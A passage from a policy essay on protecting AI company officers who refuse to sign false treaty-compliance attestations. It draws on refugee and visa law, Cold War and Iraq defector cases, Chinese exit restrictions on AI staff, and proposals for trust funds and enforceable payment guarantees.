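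The Convention also denies refugee status to people in danger if there are serious reasons to think they have committed a war crime, a crime against humanity or a serious non-political crime, or have acted against the purposes of the United Nations. One false signature under threat would probably not exclude someone. An executive who had run a secret programme for years and signed repeatedly would be at more risk of exclusion, particularly if the programme had military uses. If diplomats tried to strengthen an AI agreement by making violations an international crime, they would make this problem worse by excluding the witnesses they most need. States offering a guarantee would have to specify which earlier acts they forgive.

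A person still in their home country is not legally a refugee, however strong their case. The Convention does not entitle anyone to a visa or a flight. Marku left on a visa in someone else's name and had to leave her daughters behind because she could not get visas for them.

### Visas for people whom governments want

The United States has several times passed laws that avoid these difficulties. The oldest arose from promises of entry that officials had no power to make. The CIA's *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007), a declassified draft of an internal history, describes how American intelligence officers tried to bring their wartime agents to the United States after 1945. Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who had worked for them in Italy, was number 202 in the queue for Hungarian immigrants in late 1946 and did not leave Germany until the spring of 1948. A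 1946 staff memorandum warned that no American official could guarantee anyone's entry, and that earlier promises had caused "serious embarrassment". The US Army kept some Soviet defectors in Germany and handed others back, depending on their rank and the whims of the officers who received them.

Under the CIA Act of 1949, a person and their immediate family receive permanent residence, regardless of any other immigration law, if the Director of Central Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Commissioner of Immigration agree that the person's entry serves national security or the intelligence mission. This mattered at the time mainly because immigration law excluded communists. It would matter again for Chinese executives, since American law still bars many Communist Party members from permanent residence.

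The limit of one hundred a year includes relatives, so it would cover twenty-five officers with families of four. If ten developers had five signers each, families of that size would total 200 people. They would exceed the limit only if many fled in the same year, and the CIA has used the power sparingly. The director told the Attorney General in 1949 that he would use it only for urgent operational needs, and the agency brought in two people under it in 1949 and 1950.

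For a signer, the Act's greater weakness is that it lets three officials admit someone but gives that person no right to enter. In 1950 the government defined a defector as someone of special interest for their information, operational usefulness or propaganda value. An officer who refuses and says nothing has little to offer except propaganda value. The Act's wording seems to allow the officials to decide before anyone flees, and an AI agreement that named its signers would give them a list of people to consider. An officer would then know before any order came that the decision had been made.

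Beri and Baker suggest a different visa, the S visa, for AI whistleblowers abroad. Congress created it in 1994 for informants, with annual limits of 200 for people who know about criminal organisations and 50 for those who know about terrorism. A law enforcement agency has to apply on the informant's behalf, and the visa lasts up to three years, though it can lead to permanent residence. One use they have in mind is detecting violations of American export controls, such as chip smuggling, where there is an American crime to prosecute. A foreign government's lie under a treaty may not break any American law. The S visa also depends on supplying information, so it would suit an officer who brings evidence but would not help one who has only refused to sign.

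The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 is the better model for signers, because applicants qualified through their expertise and did not have to be in danger or inform on anyone. The Act waived the usual job offer requirement for up to 750 scientists, not counting their spouses and children. It lapsed after four years, and Congress revived it in 2002 with a limit of 950. A country could similarly let AI officers qualify through their post as signers and issue their visas when the agreement takes effect. That would avoid most disputes over which events should trigger the right to enter. But a signer's own government would see the visas as a standing invitation for its most valuable executives to leave. It might respond by forbidding signers to accept them or by choosing signers who would not want them.

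All these laws are American, so they do not help an officer whom the American government has ordered to lie. Other countries would need their own laws, preferably passed before an officer from a powerful ally seeks protection.

### Foreign employees

Many people at American AI companies are not citizens, and some could become signers. Ganz and Koch warn that an employee who loses a job for speaking out can also lose the right to stay in the country, which makes it hard to fight the case. Holders of the most common skilled-worker visa generally have up to 60 days to find another employer or leave. The guide proposes temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe the wrongdoing occurred.

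That would help against a dishonest company but would be of little use against a dishonest state, because the government that ordered the false signature would also decide who may stay. Refugee law also has a gap. A claim depends on what a person has to fear in their country of nationality, so an Indian citizen who refused an American order would have no claim if India were safe for them. They could go home, so they would be better off than an American colleague with nowhere else to live, but their family, house and career might all be in California. A Chinese or Russian citizen might be afraid to return after years at an American laboratory. A guarantee that covered everyone who holds the post, whatever their nationality, would avoid these differences.

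### Checking that a refuser is genuine

A receiving state will want to know whether a newcomer is a spy. The case of Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB (the Soviet security service), shows how badly a government can investigate this. In *Testimony of John Hart* (1978), a retired CIA officer who had studied the agency's files on the case described it to a congressional committee.

Nosenko approached the Americans in Geneva in 1962, while guarding a Soviet delegation. His information led them to 52 microphones in the walls of their Moscow embassy and to a Soviet agent high in a Western European government. The officer who questioned him reported that Nosenko had conclusively proved he was genuine. Then an earlier defector, whom psychiatric examiners had diagnosed as paranoid, told the CIA that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. A small group of officers decided that Nosenko was that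 man.

When Nosenko defected in January 1964, the same officer promised him $50,000, another $10,000 for his help in exposing the agent, and a contract worth $25,000 a year. The CIA already believed he was a plant and made the promise to keep him from suspecting this. In April it gave him a lie-detector test, having planned beforehand to tell him he had failed. It then locked him up in conditions copied from the KGB's treatment of an American professor. It held him for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them.

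Much of the evidence against Nosenko came from the CIA's own mistakes. The supposed transcripts of the 1962 meetings were based on notes by an officer who spoke limited Russian, and Nosenko had been drunk at the meetings. He said he had attended a naval preparatory school named after the general Mikhail Frunze. The transcript wrongly listed him as a graduate of the much more prestigious Frunze Military Academy, and his questioners later treated this as a lie. Another Soviet defector compared the transcripts with the tapes and reported about 150 discrepancies, but Hart found no sign that anyone had asked the defector for a full list.

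The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine. Hart, speaking for the agency, strongly criticized the CIA officers involved. One of them, Tennent Bagley, still argued in a 2007 book that Nosenko had been a plant. Even if Bagley was right, a company officer deciding whether to trust a foreign government's promise would learn from the case that a government had made one in January and broken it in April.

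Signers should be easier to check than spies. Their names and careers are public, and the verifier can compare what they say with inspection findings and satellite images. A cheating state would also take a serious risk by planting a false refuser, because the refusal would draw inspectors to its own companies. It might take that risk if it had hidden the evidence well and hoped that a fruitless inspection would discredit the next officer to refuse. A more probable motive would be to place someone inside a foreign AI company.

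The receiving state can guard against that risk without detaining anyone. It can admit the officer on proof of identity and of the missing signature, leave the truth of the allegations to the verifier, and keep the officer away from sensitive AI work until it is satisfied. The people who decide whether to believe the officer should not also control the officer's liberty. The CIA team handling Nosenko had both powers. A deadline would help only if missing it had consequences. In August 1966, CIA director Richard Helms gave the team 60 days to finish. They asked to question Nosenko under a drug, which Helms refused, and then strapped him to a lie detector for long sessions over ten days in October. Nosenko stayed confined until the following August, when the CIA's Office of Security took over the case.

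## Getting the signer and the family out of the country

A right to enter another country helps only people who can leave their own. The receiving state can prepare visas, money and protection years ahead. Leaving is harder because the state that issued the order controls the border, and it has to stop only a handful of people whose names it already knows.

A family is harder to get out than one person. If each member of a family of four independently had a 90% chance of getting through the border, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time, well short of what the officer in the earlier model needed. Travelling together might improve the odds, but a senior executive who takes a spouse and two children abroad a week before the deadline is easy to notice.

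### Travel limits on AI staff in China

China has gone much further than the United States in restricting the travel of AI staff, although many of the details come from anonymous sources. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had handed their passports to its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The Decoder, another technology site, noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had imposed the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States.

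By 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people who did advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The rule is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff.

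The rule on families may matter more for an exit guarantee than the rule on executives, because it blocks the simplest plan, in which the family goes on holiday and the officer joins them after a business trip. It may also change who becomes a signer. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, relays Bloomberg's conclusion that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Most of those who rise to senior posts would then be people who chose to stay.

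A regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026 also adds grounds for exit bans. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for illegal border crossing or for crimes abroad last between six months and three years, but the article sets no time limit on a technology ban. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception would probably apply to an officer who knew about a hidden AI programme, so the officer might first learn of the ban at passport control.

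Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, write that under the regulation's terms, an exit ban on technology grounds requires an actual violation and cannot rest on someone's occupation or employer alone. They also distinguish a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer holding someone's passport, which is generally an internal matter. But they note that an older law lets the authorities stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests. That law doesn't require a violation, and it would easily cover an executive who could tell a foreign verifier about a secret training run.

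According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), China's internet regulator said the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not citizens with legitimate reasons to go abroad. A signer who planned to refuse would find it hard to claim such a reason. Article 3 of the regulation also lets officials refuse exit to people who lie about why they are travelling, so inventing a holiday would give them another ground for a ban.

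A signer who lives abroad is still in danger if they can be persuaded to come back. Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI start-up Manus, lived in Singapore, where the company had moved from Beijing before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned them to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China blocked the sale the following month. Fortune (2026) adds that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when it may investigate them. A signer who is abroad when the order comes should therefore not go home to discuss it, and a guarantee would have to start paying the family's living costs the same week.

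### What the United States can do to its own citizens

An American citizen does not need the government's permission to go abroad, and officials do not routinely inspect passports at departure. But airlines send passenger lists to the government before international flights, and executives with security clearances must report foreign trips in advance. The wartime Manhattan Project controlled where its staff went and whom they met, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. A secret government AI project could impose similar limits.

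The government can also revoke a passport. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of Philip Agee's passport on grounds of damage to national security and foreign policy. Agee was a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's personnel abroad. Federal regulations also allow revocation when a citizen is wanted on a felony warrant. A government that had ordered a false attestation could accuse the officer of disclosing classified information and obtain such a warrant within days.

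Revoking a passport can strand someone who has already left the country, as it did Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. After telling his employer that he needed medical leave, he flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong in May 2013 with classified documents about surveillance. In June prosecutors charged him with theft and espionage offences, and the State Department revoked his passport. American officials said they revoked it before he flew to Moscow on June 23. He had planned to continue to Latin America but spent almost six weeks in the transit area of Sheremetyevo airport.

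WikiLeaks, which was helping Edward Snowden, said he had asked 21 countries for asylum. Several European governments replied that he could apply only from within their territory. Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua were willing to take him, but he had no safe way to reach them. An Ecuadorian consul in London had issued him a safe-conduct document, but Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, said the consul had acted without authority. On July 2, 2013, the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna after several European countries refused to let it cross their airspace, apparently because they suspected Snowden was on board. Russia gave him temporary asylum on August 1. His partner, Lindsay Mills, joined him there in 2014.

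Snowden left the United States easily because nobody was looking for him yet. An American signer could probably do the same with their family before the government suspected a refusal. Reaching a country that would let them stay could be much harder. The MIRI draft treaty provides for safe-conduct documents, but Snowden's experience suggests that these work only if the issuing government's top leaders approve them and airlines and transit countries recognize them. A receiving state would do better to issue its own travel documents when the signer takes the post, and to plan a direct flight.

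Snowden took a very large number of secret documents, which let prosecutors bring serious charges and gave American allies a reason not to help him. An officer who refused to sign but took no documents would be easier for an ally to accept in that respect.

### The right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad

The closest precedent in arms control is a power that inspectors received in Iraq and never used. On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear inspections, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

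The resolution entitled both bodies to the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes. They could interview anyone in private, "inside or outside of Iraq", without an Iraqi official present, and could arrange for the person's family to travel too. In practice the inspectors would choose a scientist from the list, tell Iraq to let the scientist and family leave, and fly them somewhere safe, such as Cyprus, where UNMOVIC had a field office. After the interview the scientist could decide whether to return.

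The American government pressed hard for this power, partly because an earlier defection had yielded so much. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents it had hidden from inspectors. Iraqis also knew that Kamel had returned in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and that gunmen had killed him within days.

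Blix was sceptical, saying in December 2002 that his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were not "a defection agency". The plan had practical problems. An Iraqi scientist might have parents, brothers, sisters and cousins, and the inspectors could not fly all of them to Cyprus. Anyone who agreed to go would look like a traitor even before revealing anything. The resolution also did not oblige any country to admit the scientists afterwards. Senator Joe Biden sponsored a bill to give some of them and their families American visas, but it never became law.

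No interviews took place abroad, and even private interviews inside Iraq were hard to get. On January 27, 2003, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had asked eleven people for private interviews and that none would speak without an Iraqi official present. By March 7 the inspectors had asked 38 people, and ten had accepted their terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix said that day that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that he intended to request interviews abroad shortly. The inspectors withdrew on March 18, and the American-led invasion began within two days.

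Lack of time was one reason, since the inspections lasted less than four months and Blix left this power until last. Fear was probably another. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Council in February that Saddam Hussein had threatened to treat any scientist who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Much of that speech turned out to be wrong, and this claim may be too, but scientists who remembered Kamel had reason to be afraid even without an explicit threat.

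American officials treated Iraqi scientists' reluctance to talk privately as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles, so most of the scientists who declined had no hidden weapons to reveal. A verifier of an AI agreement should therefore be careful about treating an officer's refusal to travel as a sign of guilt.

Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, buried components and plans in his garden after the 1991 Gulf War. He kept silent about them throughout the inspections and disclosed them only after Saddam Hussein had fallen. The United States then took him and his family in.

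On paper, this was about the strongest power inspectors could have. The Security Council had made it binding on Iraq, a weak state under threat of invasion, and the inspectors did not need Iraq's permission to use it. An agreement that includes the United States and China could not threaten either of them in the same way. Its drafters might still do better by making travel routine from the first year, so that inspectors would not have to single anyone out during a crisis.

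### An officer abroad with a family at home

The case of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, suggests why it is dangerous for the officer to leave before the family. Amiri disappeared in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Mecca and later surfaced in the United States, while his wife and young son were still in Iran. American officials told reporters that he had been a CIA source inside Iran, had come willingly and had received about $5 million, which he could not take home.

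In June 2010 several videos of Amiri appeared. In one he said that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said that he was free and continuing his studies. The next month he went to the office that handled Iran's affairs in Washington and asked to go home. His family and a senior official welcomed him at Tehran airport. A court later convicted him in secret, and in August 2016 Iran's judiciary confirmed that it had executed him for giving secrets to the United States. His mother told the BBC that his body had rope marks around the neck.

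Accounts differ on the role Amiri's family played in his return to Iran. Some American officials said Iran had threatened his relatives to make him return, while others put more weight on how much he missed his son. The evidence doesn't establish that Iran made a threat. Amiri insisted that the CIA had kidnapped him, but he would have had to say so to have any chance of surviving in Iran. On either of the officials' accounts, a safe country and a large sum of money were not enough to keep him away from his wife and child.

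Governments have also held relatives for years without persuading the defector to come back. Viktor Korchnoi, a Soviet chess grandmaster, defected at a tournament in Amsterdam in 1976. The Soviet Union refused to let his wife and son follow him and jailed the son for avoiding military service. They could not leave until 1982, six years after he defected. An officer deciding whether to refuse would have to consider both outcomes, even though a long separation is the better of the two.

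### Regular travel to a neutral facility

Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that would avoid some of the problems that arose in Iraq. The inspected state would designate a group of people who are certain to know whether it is complying. Each would regularly travel alone to a secure facility in a neutral place, where they could report a violation without the state listening. In a footnote, they add that the scheme could also let a whistleblower and their family "gain permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned third party state".

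The scheme would need the consent of three governments. The inspected state would have to accept it and let the designated staff leave for every trip, the host would have to allow the facility, and the non-aligned state would have to promise admission. Because the trips would be routine, an officer would not need an excuse to go, and a sudden refusal to let someone travel would alert the verifier.

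The footnote does not explain how the family would reach the sanctuary. If only the officer travels, the spouse and children are at home when the officer decides whether to speak, as Amiri's were. To leave, they would need separate permission from the government the officer had just accused. The scheme reliably gets the officer out but may leave the family in more danger than before.

Sanctuary also conflicts with secrecy. To limit what the verifier learns, Harack and colleagues suggest that each visitor might ideally transmit a single bit, a yes or no, with the answers combined before either side sees them. Another version has a large group use a digital system over many days and releases only anonymous results. Both versions protect people who intend to go home. An officer who stays behind when the others leave has identified themselves, and could also tell the verifier everything else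 they know. Harack and colleagues warn that the risk of such disclosures would affect whether states agreed to such a scheme.

They also assume that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in free societies, but not in closed ones, such as militaries and secret government projects. A state that orders a false attestation is probably hiding a closed project.

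### Routine visits to a building nearby

Baker and colleagues propose a secure building for confidential reports close to the company's offices. The home state would have to let the verifier control a site on its territory and allow the visits to continue. This is a smaller concession than allowing foreign travel, because nobody leaves the country. To stop a company from sending impostors, the verifier could check visitors' identities against publications and social media and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require.

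The visits could also help an officer find out that a declaration is false. Baker and colleagues describe a room where employees can read the company's declarations about their own work on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. This would keep the company's secrets from the verifier and prevent the company from seeing which lines an employee stopped to read.

After the visit, the officer and the family are still in the country. The relatives are safer than under any plan that involves fleeing as long as the report stays secret, but they have no protection if it leaks. An embassy can shelter people because local police may not enter it, but it cannot get them out of the country until the host government lets them go. The Chinese physicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests,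 and stayed for more than a year before China allowed them to leave.

The nearby building could still help arrange an exit. During a routine visit, an officer could say that they expected to refuse, list their family members and learn which documents were ready. The verifier could then pass the request to the receiving state without any message that the officer's government might intercept.

### Signing abroad with the family present

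Neither proposal deals with the family's journey. An agreement could do so by requiring the signers from every member state to travel to a neutral country once a year, with their spouses and children, for a week or two. Each signer would have a private interview there and then sign or refuse. A signature made anywhere else would not count. If a signer, spouse or child were absent without explanation, the verifier would treat the signature as missing.

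If every signer travelled abroad with their family to sign the statement, an officer who refused would already be out of the country with the people they would most want to bring. Those who signed honestly would go home, and the trip would not mark anyone as disloyal because everyone would make it. For the fifty signers and their families imagined earlier, that is about 200 travellers a year, a small expense for governments monitoring an entire industry.

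The home state would have to consent when it joined the agreement and again each time a family reached the border. China would have to exempt these families from its approval rule or grant approval in advance. The host country would have to let refusers stay until a receiving state took them, so visas should be ready before the trip. The family would also have to agree. A spouse with a career or a teenager with friends at home might not want to move abroad, and they could not go back to pack once the officer had refused. They would need to discuss the move beforehand, possibly in a home where the state was listening.

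Parents, siblings and adult children would usually remain in the country, where the state could still threaten them. Letting more relatives travel with the signer would reduce this danger but not remove it, and a government might reasonably object to sending three generations of a family abroad so that one person can sign a statement. The agreement could instead require the home state to let named relatives leave within a fixed period after a refusal, and count each relative it held back as a separate violation. The verifier could then demand that those relatives be allowed to leave, but they might still wait as long as Korchnoi's wife and son did.

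A government could also give its order by telephone on the morning of the signing, when the officer had made no plans. The officer would then have only hours to decide, but would already be abroad with their spouse and children. If the government kept the children at home, their absence would alert the verifier before anyone signed, without the officer having to accuse anybody.

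## Money, safety and promises kept after arrival

An officer who gets abroad with the family depends on another government's promise for decades. The receiving state has to keep that promise every year, through elections and budget cuts, whereas the earlier model treated it as kept or broken once. If the state has a 2% chance of going back on its word in any given year, it has only about a 55% chance of keeping the promise for thirty years. That is below the 62.5% that the model's officer needed even with a certain escape. To reach the 80% in the model's main example, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.74%. Requiring the promise to last all thirty years is a little too strict, because a promise broken in the twenty-fifth year, when the children have grown up, does less harm than one broken in the first.

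The United States has resettled defectors since the 1940s, and journalists, senators and judges have all examined how well it looked after them.

### What defectors received

Defectors whom the CIA sponsored first spent weeks or months in a safe house, answering questions about everything they knew. A separate resettlement office then took over. Joseph Augustyn, who became its head in 1999, describes its usual support in The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*. The office gave most families new identities, a stipend and a good house, taught them English if necessary, and gave them some say in where they lived. It also told them to stop contacting people back home, sometimes including a mother or brother, because a call could reveal where they were.

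Each defector also had a case officer, who helped with anything from medical problems and house purchases to trouble with the police (Denson and Wolman, 2023, *Inside the CIA's bureau for hiding defectors*). Because a defector might turn out to be a double agent, case officers used false names, took roundabout routes to meetings and could not invite defectors home.

How much support people received depended on what they brought. In *It's Cold Coming Out*, a New York Times Magazine article, Wise (1989) reports three groups described by William Geimer, the president of a private aid group. The "110s", named after the public law that admitted them, were mostly intelligence officers and people who had spied for the United States. The CIA paid them well and intended, without telling them, to support them for life if necessary. The "55s", so called because they got about half as much, were mostly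 diplomats, soldiers and officials. Everyone else, including students, athletes and minor officials, received "a hearty handshake and that's it".

Geimer suggested that keeping the 110s unsure of their future payments helped the CIA control them. But a commitment cannot persuade people to leave home if they don't know about it. An AI officer who refused to sign and revealed nothing would probably have fallen into the second or third group.

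Even generous payments could be lost. According to Wise, Anatoly Bogaty, a former acting KGB chief in Morocco, lost almost a million dollars he had given to an investment adviser whom the CIA had recommended.

### The Senate hearings of 1987

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Federal government's handling of Soviet and Communist bloc defectors* records hearings held on October 8, 9 and 21, 1987. The chairman was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat. That August, Nunn (1987) had told the CIA's director in *Letter to William H. Webster from Sam Nunn* that most people who fled communist countries did not qualify for the agency's support. Some of them still had unusual knowledge, and no part of the government was responsible for helping them or learning from them. In a note on the invitation, a CIA official complained that the agency had spent two months trying to convince Nunn's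 staff that it was "only a bystander" to the private groups that did this work.

Webster testified on the first day, as did William Odom, head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The CIA's *Defector Hearings* (1987) lists Geimer as a witness on the third day, along with a retired head of military intelligence, the director of an Army office that studied Soviet forces, and several people who had left the Soviet Union, including a former diplomat, a former party official and a sergeant who had defected in Afghanistan.

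The subcommittee's staff reported that the CIA, the immigration service and the State Department often failed to interview defectors properly or to help them adjust, financially or psychologically. The problems were worst for people of lower rank, such as scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors*. The Christian Science Monitor's *US vacuum in handling Soviet defectors* reports that, according to the staff, most defectors seemed to wish they had been "'squeezed' a little more", although the Soviet press often said that the Americans squeezed defectors like lemons and threw them away. Officials had never questioned some of them, and others had spent years doing odd jobs.

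Those defectors wanted somebody to value what they knew. But a programme that pays for information will put pressure on officers to talk even if they would rather keep their country's secrets, so the guarantee should pay the same amount whether or not the officer says anything more.

Odom also noticed hostility to the émigrés' views, because many American scholars thought better of the Soviet Union than the émigrés did. An AI officer who says that a treaty is failing could get a similar reception from the diplomats and researchers who negotiated it.

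### Yurchenko, Gundarev and the limits of reform

Vitaly Yurchenko, who ran the KGB's spying in North America, defected on August 1, 1985. Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018) reports that within two or three hours of reaching a safe house in Virginia, he had given his questioners clues to the identities of two Americans who were passing secrets to the KGB. One escaped to Moscow and the other received a life sentence. On November 2, Yurchenko walked out of a Washington restaurant, leaving his CIA escort behind. Two days later, he told reporters at the Soviet embassy that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him, which American officials denied. He then flew home to the Soviet Union.

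Some people suspected that the KGB had sent Yurchenko, though Wise found that most counterintelligence officials thought he was genuine. If they were right, the CIA had treated a frightened man carelessly. The Los Angeles Times' *Defectors*, a 1989 commentary, recounts that officers questioned him in English over his objections and that officials gave his secrets to the press almost at once. A woman he loved refused to join him, and he missed his children. He left after three months and a day. Vladimir Sakharov, a Soviet diplomat who had defected in 1971, told Richey (1985), in *Defectors*, that remorse sets in during the third month. Sakharov had hidden his own remorse from his questioners because he was afraid of them.

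Webster told the Senate that defectors who go back often do so out of "plain homesickness". He was probably right about some of them. Shahram Amiri, the Iranian scientist, had safety and money in the United States and still returned to his wife and son. But how the receiving state treats defectors affects how homesick they become. The 1989 commentary says that few things matter more to defectors than speaking their own language, and that the CIA by then had trouble finding fluent Russian speakers.

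Viktor Gundarev, a KGB colonel in Athens who fled in February 1986 with his seven-year-old son and the woman he later married, had different complaints. In June 1989 he telephoned Wise to say he was thinking of going back. The CIA was paying him more than $30,000 a year, which he said did not cover his mortgage, his taxes and his son's future. He was angrier about documents. He said the agency had taken more than two years to get the family green cards and Social Security numbers, and had never given him a work history to go with his new name. He could not apply for a job because an employer would ask where he had worked before. He had written to Webster in April and received no answer.

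The CIA replied that it had paid Gundarev a substantial amount and that he had rejected its efforts to place him with suitable firms. Gundarev said there had been one offer, and that the meeting with the company never took place. Either way, he was 49, healthy and articulate, and had been in the country for more than three years without a job.

By then the CIA had changed its defector programme. Webster testified in 1987 that the agency had assigned many more officers to defectors since Yurchenko left. In 1989 a spokesman listed a larger budget, more staff who spoke the right languages, better psychological counselling and an outside board to hear grievances. Former officials who followed the programme agreed that it had improved. Gundarev arrived three months after Yurchenko left, so he may at first have been handled under the old system, but he was still complaining in the fourth year of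 reform.

Defectors also had help from outside the government. Geimer had been the lawyer for Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official at the United Nations who defected. He later set up the Jamestown Foundation with money from business associates in Chicago. The foundation found defectors jobs and housing, enrolled them in English lessons, introduced them to Americans and other émigrés, and spoke up for them. Geimer said he had complained privately to the CIA for years without result. In June 1989 he gave the congressional intelligence committees a six-page critique. Wise published Gundarev's story on July 9, and the Senate committee began closed hearings within about two weeks.

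A more recent case suggests the reforms did not solve everything. Jan Neumann, a former officer of Russia's security service, and his wife Victorya walked into the American embassy in the Dominican Republic in May 2008. Newsweek (2016) reports that the CIA helped bring them to the United States but never admitted them to its resettlement programme. Neumann believes this was partly because he would not betray honest colleagues. Instead, the FBI used the couple as undercover agents against money launderers. They received about $1 million over five years, most of it from the FBI, and say agents repeatedly promised them permanent papers. The FBI ended the relationship in June 2013, and days later the government cancelled their temporary permission to stay.

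The Neumanns then faced deportation to Russia until September 2016, when an immigration judge granted Victorya asylum and allowed both to remain. Most of the story comes from the couple, and the FBI would not comment. Whether or not their account is accurate, the FBI had no power to grant asylum, so if its agents promised the couple a permanent home, they promised something only another agency could give.

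### Whether a defector can sue

Neumann's lawyers gave notice in 2014 that he meant to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) leaves a former spy almost no chance of enforcing a secret promise in an American court.

The couple in that case, who called themselves John and Jane Doe, said that John had been a senior diplomat for an enemy country. When they asked to defect, CIA officers persuaded them to stay and spy first, promising "financial and personal security for life". After several years they moved to the United States under new names. The CIA helped John find a job and reduced his stipend as his salary rose, until he agreed to give up the stipend while he was working. In 1997 he lost the job in a corporate merger. The CIA restricted what work he could do, and he found nothing else. The agency first told the couple that it had no money for them, and later that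 they had already received enough for their services. They appealed to the director and then to a panel of former officials, and lost both appeals.

The government never confirmed or denied any of this, and the judges did not decide whether it was true. They ruled unanimously that no court could hear the case, relying on *Totten v. United States*, a decision from 1876. In that case, William Lloyd's estate sued for the $200 a month that it said President Lincoln had promised him in 1861 for spying behind Confederate lines. The lower court found that Lloyd had done the work and not received full pay. The Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln could make such a contract, but reasoned that both men must have understood that it would stay secret forever, and that suing over it would break that condition.

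The Does argued that their claim was different because it rested on the constitutional right to fair procedures, not a contract. The judges answered that the rule covers any claim that depends on proving a secret spying relationship. They thought closed hearings were too risky because even a small chance of exposure might scare off other sources. They also worried that former spies could extract settlements by threatening to reveal secrets in court.

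Augustyn told The Cipher Brief that the CIA is responsible for its defectors "for the rest of their lives". In the Does' case, another CIA official swore that no regulation required the agency to support them for life, and the judges found no enforceable commitment in the 1949 Act either. Both statements could be true, because Augustyn was describing the office's practice and the other official was describing its legal obligations.

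An AI officer could be in a much stronger position than Lloyd and the Does. The *Totten* rule protects secrets, but an exit guarantee could be a published law covering named posts, and every member state could see that a signature was missing. A court could hear the officer's claim without revealing that anyone had spied. An officer who signed and secretly reported to an intelligence agency would be much closer to Lloyd and the Does. Justice John Paul Stevens noted in 2005 that Congress can change the rule, so a law creating the guarantee could expressly let these officers sue as well.

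### Making the promise firmer

The law should state that the government "shall pay" a qualifying signer a fixed sum each year. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion because a statute used the words "shall pay", even though Congress had never provided the money. The same wording should support a similar claim by a signer. A later legislature could repeal the law, so it should provide that repeal does not affect anyone who has already refused to sign, and the treaty should repeat the obligation to pay.

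Setting the money aside in advance would protect it better from budget cuts. If the guarantee pays a family $150,000 a year for thirty years, and the invested money earns 2% a year above inflation, the receiving state would need to deposit about $3.4 million per family. Covering all fifty signers imagined earlier would take $168 million. A fund for ten families would need about $34 million, but the state would have to refill it after each use.

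Hostile governments have used such an account before. Under the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, Iran placed $1 billion with a Dutch bank to pay awards that an international tribunal made to American claimants, and agreed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The claimants collected more than $2 billion, though Iran stopped keeping the balance above the minimum in the 1990s. An exit fund would be easier to maintain because the depositor would be a state that wants the guarantee to work.

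An independent trustee should hold the fund and pay it out under published conditions. The officials who question the officer would then not control the payments, which would remove the power over defectors that Geimer described. The trustee should pay in instalments to limit losses like Bogaty's. If the United States gave the order, it could threaten to cut off a foreign bank's access to dollars, so the safest holder would probably be a central bank in a third country, with the money in another currency.

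The right to sue would be of little use if a case took as long as the Does', which ended almost eight years after John lost his job. Payments should therefore continue until a court or arbitrator has ruled, and the trustee should pay for the family's lawyer. A trustee cannot guarantee residence, so the receiving state should grant it permanently on arrival, or at the latest once the officer has given the reasons for refusing. The family's right to stay would then never depend on an agency's continuing interest in them.

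### Attacks on people who have left

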